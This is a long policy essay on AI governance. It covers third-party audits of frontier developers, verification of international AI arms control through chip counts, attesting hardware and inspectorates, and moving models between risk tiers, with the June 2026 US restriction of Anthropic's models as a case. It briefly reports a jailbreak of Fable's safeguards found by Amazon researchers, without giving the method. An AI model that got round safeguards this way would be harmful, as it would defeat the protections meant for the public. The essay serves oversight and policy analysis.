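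Evaluators employed by the government don't depend on a company's goodwill for their next contract. If they work inside the company, they can learn about a model months before its release and notice when staff stop using a safeguard. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to the most capable models, but it does so case by case.

Working inside the company doesn't guarantee that evaluators will examine it thoroughly, however. Evaluators who see only the documents the company selects would have to take almost as much on trust as AAL-1 auditors, even if they stayed for years. Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, or hope to get a much better-paid job at the company. The regulator could rotate its evaluators and make them wait before joining the industry, but both measures would make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

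Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the necessary expertise and speed. But they expect AAL-4 to need government involvement, because private auditors lack enforcement powers and access to national security information. It seems sensible for private specialists to run most of the tests, and for government evaluators to decide what must be examined and have the power to act on the findings.

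An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, relied much more on private auditors. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released it in June 2026. According to the California Assembly committee, it would have required large frontier developers to hire a government-licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would have had access to staff and unredacted records, and a federal centre could have referred its findings to the attorney general.

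A weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028.

### Trade secrets and release delays

Trade associations have resisted compulsory audits for years. The California Assembly committee found that, as of July 2026, the state had never enacted an AI audit requirement, although earlier versions of several bills had contained one. New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

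In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations said that AI auditing barely existed as a profession. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, clear standards and a duty to protect trade secrets. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for choosing and supervising auditors.

That explains only part of the resistance. When SB 813 proposed such a framework, the Chamber opposed it unless amended, arguing that the planned seven-person commission couldn't master the safety standards of every industry that uses AI. This criticism was reasonable, but the final law has no compulsory audits as well as no commission.

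Leading developers have been more willing than the associations to accept outside assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring frontier models to pass outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to aircraft certification and wanted the government to be able to block models that fail.

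Anthropic has proposed one way to protect secrets. Evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. They couldn't reveal details such as a model's architecture, size or cost, but they would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company, including its redactions and its behaviour during the review. They could therefore tell the public that the company withheld something important without saying what it was.

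Delay is a harder problem. A three-week audit before every release would heavily burden a company that changes its models every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would get their own reviews, and automated monitoring would cover day-to-day changes. An auditor who already knows the company can examine a new model faster than one who doesn't.

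An audit has to delay a model's release somewhat if it is to prevent harm. The yearly audit in Illinois does not have to delay any release, so an auditor may discover a dangerous fault months after the public gets the model.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of these schemes let the developer choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as it doesn't depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues want the same rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

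Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares private AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, just as licensed AI auditors would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl also mentions the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose accountants paid a fine of $745,000, less than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit.

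A company that shops for an auditor can pass an audit it should fail, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious fault. A company that must accept the first result has a 30 percent chance of passing with the fault, but one that can try three auditors and publish the best result has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³). Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they hire, including those they dismiss, would make such shopping much harder.

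Supporters of licensed private verifiers think competition will improve audits. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, the nonprofit sponsor of SB 813, argues that verifiers working to government standards could keep technical findings separate from political decisions. The government would set the outcomes it wants and could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to deliver them. The philanthropic Omidyar Network told California lawmakers that this would be flexible and market-based. Verifiers could also adopt new tests faster than a government department.

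Scholl replies that verifiers would compete on speed and price while doing the minimum that the government required. Scholl's prediction is more convincing where a developer chooses its own verifier, because the people a dangerous model might harm don't pay for the audit. Losing a licence is a serious threat only if someone discovers the bad audit, and when the risk is a rare catastrophe, that may happen too late. The comparison with rating agencies is limited, because banks needed a good rating to sell their loans, whereas a developer can currently sell its models without a certificate. If governments make release depend on passing an audit, developers will have more incentive to shop for a lenient auditor.

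Random assignment would stop companies from choosing their auditors. Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive improvement. A regulator could preserve some of that competition by having a second team repeat a sample of audits and giving more work to the auditors who missed the least. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body for this kind of checking, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

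Developers could still bear the cost by paying into a common fund. Anthropic's proposal includes pooled or government funding, and at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require money from a source other than the audited company. A fund would also help because auditors would have few clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House Accord, for equal fees, would get about 17 percent of its fees from each.

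### Scarce experts and false reassurance

The people best able to audit a frontier developer have often worked for one, and many own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose this. Recent employees could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. These exceptions are reasonable while experts are scarce, provided readers of the audit report can see who had which interest.

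The shortage could soon become more obvious, since all six signatories of the accord have agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December. If demand outgrows the supply of qualified people, companies may get quick reviews from firms that know how to audit accounts but not how to find dangerous abilities in a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want accreditation for auditors and more money for training and research. Governments could also phase in audit requirements, starting with the few developers whose failures would do the most harm.

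A poor audit may be worse than none if it leads people to stop worrying. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that an AAL-1 audit would find it a quarter of the time. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is still about 16 percent. A customer who hears that the model has "passed an independent audit" may assume the chance is close to zero.

A statement of the audit's limits can correct this impression only if the public sees it. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe an audit's limits, including gaps in their access, but the description goes to the audited company. Illinois requires developers to publish only a high-level summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could fill that summary with favourable findings unless the state also requires the summary to include the gaps in access.

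## Inspection of AI between rival states

A government can order a company to admit auditors, but it has to persuade a rival state to admit inspectors. The rival may refuse even if it intends to keep an agreement, because inspectors checking its compliance may also learn how to defeat it in a war. The problem is likely to be serious for AI, since one data centre can serve businesses, spies and armed forces at the same time.

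### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to spend less on arms, when both could keep the same balance of power more cheaply. They think the main obstacle is that inspection would reveal more than whether a state is complying. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the rarity, in their view, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

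The model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state offers a settlement, starts a war or starts an arms race. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection, whether to accept any offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

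For an agreement to work, detection must be likely enough to make cheating unattractive, and inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the states don't need inspectors. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could make inspections as thorough as necessary.

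A simplified example shows how a deal can fail. Suppose that peace is worth 100 points to the two states together. The host could get 50 by shutting inspectors out and arming openly, so an agreement must give it at least 50, which leaves at most 50 for the monitoring state. Secret arming would bring the host 80 if nobody noticed and 30 if inspectors caught it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the host complies only if

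80 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* ≤ 50,

so *p* must be at least 0.6. The monitoring state would get 35 from attacking without inside knowledge, and inspections add 30 × *p* to that. It keeps the agreement only if

35 + 30 × *p* ≤ 50,

so *p* can be at most 0.5. No level of inspection meets both conditions. Paying the host more doesn't help. If it got 55, it would comply at a detection chance of 0.5, but the monitoring state would have only 45 and would prefer to attack at anything above 0.33.

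An inspection method that leaked half as much information would make the agreement workable, because the monitoring state would then keep to it even if inspections were certain to detect cheating. The states could also make cheating less valuable. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few hidden weapons would matter less.

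After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons programmes but also protected Saddam himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

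The trade-off also helps explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, but checking an army required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in important cases, but not how much of the spending it caused. An American government that wanted to remove Saddam might have gone to war even after perfect inspections.

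### Technologies that are hard to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them, looking at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

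| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied mainly on intelligence |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

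Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would reveal too much. One example is weapons that destroy satellites, which the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what each spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration thought they would expose too much about American military and civilian satellites. The last attempt failed during the same period that the two governments agreed on elaborate missile inspections, so bad relations alone can't explain the failure.

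The dead zone contains only five technologies, which Vaynman and Volpe placed there by judgement. It also includes an exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, though its members never agreed on an inspection protocol.

A trained AI model seems to belong in the dead zone, since it can switch between civilian and military work without any visible change. The computers that train it are more promising targets for inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them between missiles and biotechnology, because a large training cluster is a physical installation that draws a lot of power but may also do secret government work.

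### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides needed inspectors because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

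In an appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as a form of espionage. A secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency described the Soviet objection as a military concern, because inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union might find targets for a nuclear strike.

Suppose that seismometers record ten suspicious tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 30 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 70 percent chance. If better instruments cut the list to five, three inspections would have a 60 percent chance. Technical work could therefore have made the Soviet offer almost as effective as the American demand. But it couldn't have determined whether 60 percent was enough for either government, because that depends on how much one hidden test would matter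 and how much risk a government will accept.

According to Daley's summary of her history of nuclear verification, the arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but politicians decide what counts as "adequate". For example, a state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed ideal conditions for this trick and treated any chance of success as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences for a state caught trying it. Both sides had real technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

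Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that if inspections revealed no secrets, both governments could accept whatever level the strictest sceptics demanded. That is true in principle, but real inspections do reveal secrets, so the people who set the standard can determine whether an agreement is possible. If inspections are safe up to a detection chance of 0.8, an agreement is possible when a legislature asks for 0.6 but not when it insists on 0.9.

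Negotiators on AI would likewise have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and in Utah

The INF Treaty shows how two rivals found a level of inspection that both could accept. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The US government then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

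The final treaty limited permanent inspectors to one factory on each side, at Votkinsk and in Utah. Votkinsk was hard to inspect because it made the SS-25, a legal missile with the same first stage as the banned SS-20. Opening every container would have shown American inspectors the design of a weapon the treaty didn't cover. American engineers instead developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed.

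This was enough for an agreement, even though American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. It didn't end suspicions of spying. Coe and Vaynman mention later accusations that the scanner collected images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Political change in Moscow mattered at least as much as the scanner. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In separate talks on conventional forces, General Akhromeev warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the political leaders outvoted him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more access than the United States wanted.

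This makes it harder to use Coe and Vaynman's theory to predict agreements. Soviet leaders considered some inspections dangerous in 1983 but tolerable four years later, although the weapons and factories had changed little. For similar reasons, an AI agreement that looks impossible today could become possible, or one that looks possible could become impossible.

### Five ways to check AI, from satellites to a shared data centre

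*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state has to check that its rival's declared computers are doing what the rival says, and that the rival has no large undeclared ones. The table lists the main proposals roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What it can detect | What it may expose | When it could be ready |
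|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres and the rough scale of their activity | Location, size and working patterns | Now, as supporting evidence |
| Chip counts | Declared chips that have left their site | How much computing power a state has, and where | Now, if inspectors can enter |
| Inspection of data centres | False declarations about equipment and how it is connected | Layout, weak points and links to military work | Now for visits; later for reliable measurements |
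| Hardware that attests to its use | Training runs that break the rules or that nobody declared | Models and data, if the security fails | Two years or less to design and test one version; longer for wide use |
| Jointly trusted data centre | False claims about how a state trained or tested a model | Code, data and models, if the security fails | After several years of serious effort |

The Oxford Martin School report concludes that satellites and other outside observation show only the broad outline of a rival's computing, such as its investment in chips and electricity. Scher and Thiergart doubt that states could reliably find hidden data centres, or recognise training from power use alone if the owner tried to disguise it. They prefer to track chips, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a state can spread a training run across several small sites.

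Inspectors could count chips immediately. They would visit declared data centres, record what is there and install cameras to check that nothing leaves. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only the chip's approximate location, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the reply. Neither method would show what the chips are doing.

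Inspectors could check for violations using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors check it, and the owner shows that the unexplained computing time is too little for a violation. If a site has 10,000 chips and can account for 95 percent of their time, 360,000 chip-hours are unexplained in a 30-day month. At about 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations per chip-hour, that gap allows about 5.4 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But 20 such sites working together could reach the threshold in a month, so small gaps matter if a state has many data centres.

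Inspectors could also check a physical restriction instead of examining the work itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code, much as the scanner at Votkinsk let inspectors answer a narrow question without opening the container. But a rule about training runs doesn't limit what a state does with a model it already has.

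Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also begin soon. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple but uncertain, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the government responsible.

Hardware that verifiably records its own use would replace some of these visits with continuous evidence. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Such evidence would come close to AAL-4, the highest grade of audit assurance.

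But each state would need to trust the devices. A chip's built-in security features could give the clearest view of what it computes, but the manufacturer might have left a back door for its own government. Baker and colleagues reported in July 2025 that researchers had not yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies, and expected that, without substantial further research, determined states could evade the technical checks.

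A jointly trusted data centre would help inspectors check a register without reading a rival's secrets. Both states would examine the centre's building, computers and software. The centre would then re-run samples of the work declared in the register and reveal only whether the results matched. The samples can be small. If a state has falsified 200 segments of its records, a random 1 percent sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the centre would have to receive real code and data, so a security failure there could do more harm than anything an inspector might learn on a visit.

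Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this kind "a tall order". The more optimistic Oxford Martin School report concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres do, but could after five years of serious effort, even if states can spread training over many small sites. It predicts that verification of AI in weapons will remain limited. The two reports differ partly in emphasis, since both conclude that the technology would require heavy investment. States that want some verification before then could start with chip counts and cameras and add the more advanced hardware as it becomes trustworthy.

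### A proposed AI inspectorate

A treaty with many members would also need an organisation to run these checks. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate with three layers:

- a global monitoring network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with information that companies volunteer
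- on-site inspections after an anomaly or a member's request, and routine visits to the most important facilities
- automatic challenge inspections when computing data cross an agreed threshold

The automatic challenge is the most useful part because a measurement would trigger the inspection, so no government would have to publicly accuse another. The need to make such an accusation has helped deter states from requesting challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

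But automatic triggers can produce many false alarms. If the network checks 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them each time, it will order 120 needless inspections a year. Members might respond by raising the threshold, which would let a state cheat more before triggering an inspection. Data that companies volunteer won't solve this, because a cheating state can stop its companies from sharing anything revealing.

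Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspectorate also loses expertise because its staff can stay for only seven years. An AI inspectorate could avoid that limit, but its member states would still have to pay far more than governments usually do or rely on people who accept a large pay cut.

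The United States and China could begin by inspecting each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did, and invite other states later. They wouldn't need the whole organisation to start, but they would need the cooperation of countries that host large numbers of chips, because otherwise either side could train its models abroad.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the United States should refuse any AI arms control agreement. They expect China to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so they think the main effect of an agreement that slowed everyone would be that the United States lost its lead. They argue that inspections wouldn't help, because the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later,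 draft a phishing campaign, with no change that an inventory would show.

Some critics want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing. They cite estimates that control of these supplies could last five to ten years. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) objects more broadly that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so have no interest in the stability that American negotiators seek.

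The worry about unequal enforcement is a strong argument against an agreement that relies on promises, but a weaker one against an agreement that lets American inspectors into Chinese data centres, because inspectors could learn of a violation without relying on Chinese courts. The point about legal briefs and phishing is convincing against rules on how people use a model, but inspectors can count chips or look for large training runs without knowing what the model will later write.

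Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying chips to China, also depends on tracking chips. They describe an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise the destination of servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Denying chips, like an agreement, won't work for long unless governments can close these routes. Governments that can close them can probably also learn enough about chips to support an agreement.

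Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to act, which was a failure of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman find that inspections of Germany worked while they lasted, and that British officials worried about losing track of German forces as the Allies withdrew their inspectors in the 1920s.

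The American Academy of Arts & Sciences acknowledges that Russia broke several later agreements, but argues that American verification and timely responses helped keep it from gaining a clear military advantage. Egel and Vaynman wrote in War on the Rocks in 2021 that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Even so, a state might not be able to respond in time to a violation involving AI, because finding out may be of little use if a rival has already trained and copied a powerful model.

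The hardest objection to answer is that if a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to warn its rival. Daley, who favours preparing for verification, accepts this. Verification can't make states want mutual restraint or early warning, but it can help those that already do.

### How better monitoring can increase fears of spying

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, so the rival's politicians demand stricter checks. Those checks would reveal more, which increases the first state's fear of spying.

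AI could speed up this cycle. Software could combine records that seem harmless separately, such as electricity use, hiring, scientific publications and the times at which chips report their activity. Together, these records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state could redirect its computers to military work. The monitored state also has to consider what future software could extract from data it hands over today.

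This argument is plausible, though Daley does not measure how strong the effect would be. Better technology can also have the opposite effect. Under the INF Treaty, the scanner made an agreement easier by collecting less. Daley's main remedy is similarly that any monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

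Daley also wants a jointly trusted panel to test claims that a state could evade the checks, and to publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. This would make it harder for opponents to treat an untested trick as proof that verification is impossible, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

### American and Chinese positions

The two governments' public positions leave little room for mutual inspection. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The administration titled its July plan *Winning the Race*. Washington has since become more willing to supervise its own companies, through export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the voluntary White House Accord in September, but neither measure gives China any access.

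In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global action plan for AI and a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg, in a survey of recent policy that they say Claude largely wrote, describe the plan as covering international cooperation, technology sharing and governance. They see it as China's attempt to write the rules and slow the United States down. Even on a friendlier reading, a call for cooperation is not an offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

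The two countries could still test verification tools before agreeing to any limits. Scientists from many states spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial meetings of experts. Each side could try to hide a training run on its own computers, see whether its own inspectors found it, and share only the method and the result with the other side.

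## Moving a system to a stricter or lighter tier

An AI system's risk can change within days, so any tiered scheme needs a way to move systems between tiers. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release. It did not publish the standard the models had failed or the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

### Why a tier goes out of date

An AI system can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't update it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer and is available only to selected partners, who may use it to defend computer systems. If someone finds a general way around Fable's safeguards, the public has something close to Mythos without Anthropic changing anything.

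A model's reach can also grow. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partners in April and then to about 40 more companies. The government later approved a list of 111 further organisations, and Anthropic added about 50 to it.

A system's risk also changes when it gains new tools or moves from internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* acknowledges that test thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Even a system that hasn't changed may belong in a stricter tier if its tests underestimated it.

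### Who starts a change of tier

| Trigger | Who pulls it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date, such as a yearly review | Nobody | Accuses no one and is hard to block | Misses changes between reviews |
| A measured threshold, such as a score on a hacking test | Whoever runs the test, often the developer | Everyone knows the rule in advance | Tests make errors, and developers can aim just below the line |
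| An incident | The developer or a victim | Reflects what a system really did | Comes late, and the developer may not notice or report it |
| A whistleblower | An employee | Can reveal what a company hides | The employee may lose their job |
| An accusation | A rival, a customer or another state | Brings in evidence from outside | The accuser may have other motives |
| Discretion | A regulator | Covers dangers that nobody foresaw | Officials may give in to pressure |

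Incident triggers depend on someone reporting the incident. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reports from AI companies have not been enough, and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and more information about how the companies use AI internally.

States have avoided challenge inspections partly because they would have to accuse another government openly, but companies can complain in private. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials about Anthropic's models within a day. A domestic regulator may therefore get too many accusations, some from competitors. It should let an accusation start a check but require evidence before restricting anything.

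### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger is hard to block because no official has to decide to act, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose a regulator covers 200 model updates a year, 4 of which make a model seriously dangerous. An automatic test catches 90 percent of the dangerous updates and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will raise about 13 alarms a year, about 10 of them false. If every alarm took a model off the market for 19 days, developers would lose about 186 days of sales a year to false alarms. If every alarm instead started a three-day check during which sales stopped, they would lose about 29.

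An official with discretion could dismiss obvious false alarms, but might also dismiss real ones. If pressure from companies or politicians led officials to ignore half of the real alarms, the regulator would act on an average of 1.8 dangerous updates a year instead of 3.6.

The federal centre that tests AI models shows how such pressure could arise. An Associated Press report from November 2026, carried by El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, says the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

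Without a government trigger, the company decides whether to move a system to another tier. In April, for example, Anthropic itself chose to limit access to Mythos. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge, but also that a government review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

The best arrangement is probably to start checks automatically and let people decide what happens next. Regulators would still need some discretion to start a check themselves, because no list of thresholds will cover every danger.

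### The American restrictions of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order says that its section on these models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

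The agencies had until 1 August to finish the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order didn't define a covered frontier model and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source close to the company.

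That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, which applied "until further notice".

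Officials gave their reasons elsewhere. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the reported jailbreak had raised fears for national security, that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The security concern was serious because Mythos can find unknown software flaws and combine them into a complete attack. Herrera and Nolan report that the NSA had wanted emergency controls even before Fable's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic when it gave more organisations access, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of having ties to China.

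The jailbreak seems to have been a false alarm. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate to what it showed. The government could have checked quickly by running the same prompts on older models before issuing the order.

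The conditions for lifting the restrictions were also unclear. InfoQ (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the safety issue. A developer can do that, but strengthening the government's defences was outside Anthropic's control. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts of a third demand, for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current technology.

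On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. 9to5Mac reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

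OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month when it released the model on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the launch was limited to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step but said that it shouldn't become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

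### Licensing without published standards

Critics concluded that the government had created a licensing system without saying so. Dean Ball, who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, accepts in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the security concerns are legitimate. But he argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to be approved, so the administration will refuse approval until it has a standard. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, calls the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

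The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully require approval before release without authority from Congress. The Commerce Department relied on export law instead, and the executive order left agencies' existing powers intact. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. They regulate what crosses a border, but a model on American computers can serve users anywhere.

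A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects the administration wanted to hurt Anthropic, which it had been feuding with over military uses of Claude. The restrictions on OpenAI are some evidence against this, since its chief executive was on better terms with the president. But OpenAI got a request before its launch and clearance 12 days later, while Anthropic got an order after its launch and lost Fable for 19 days. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference in treatment was due to the models, the companies' conduct or a grudge.

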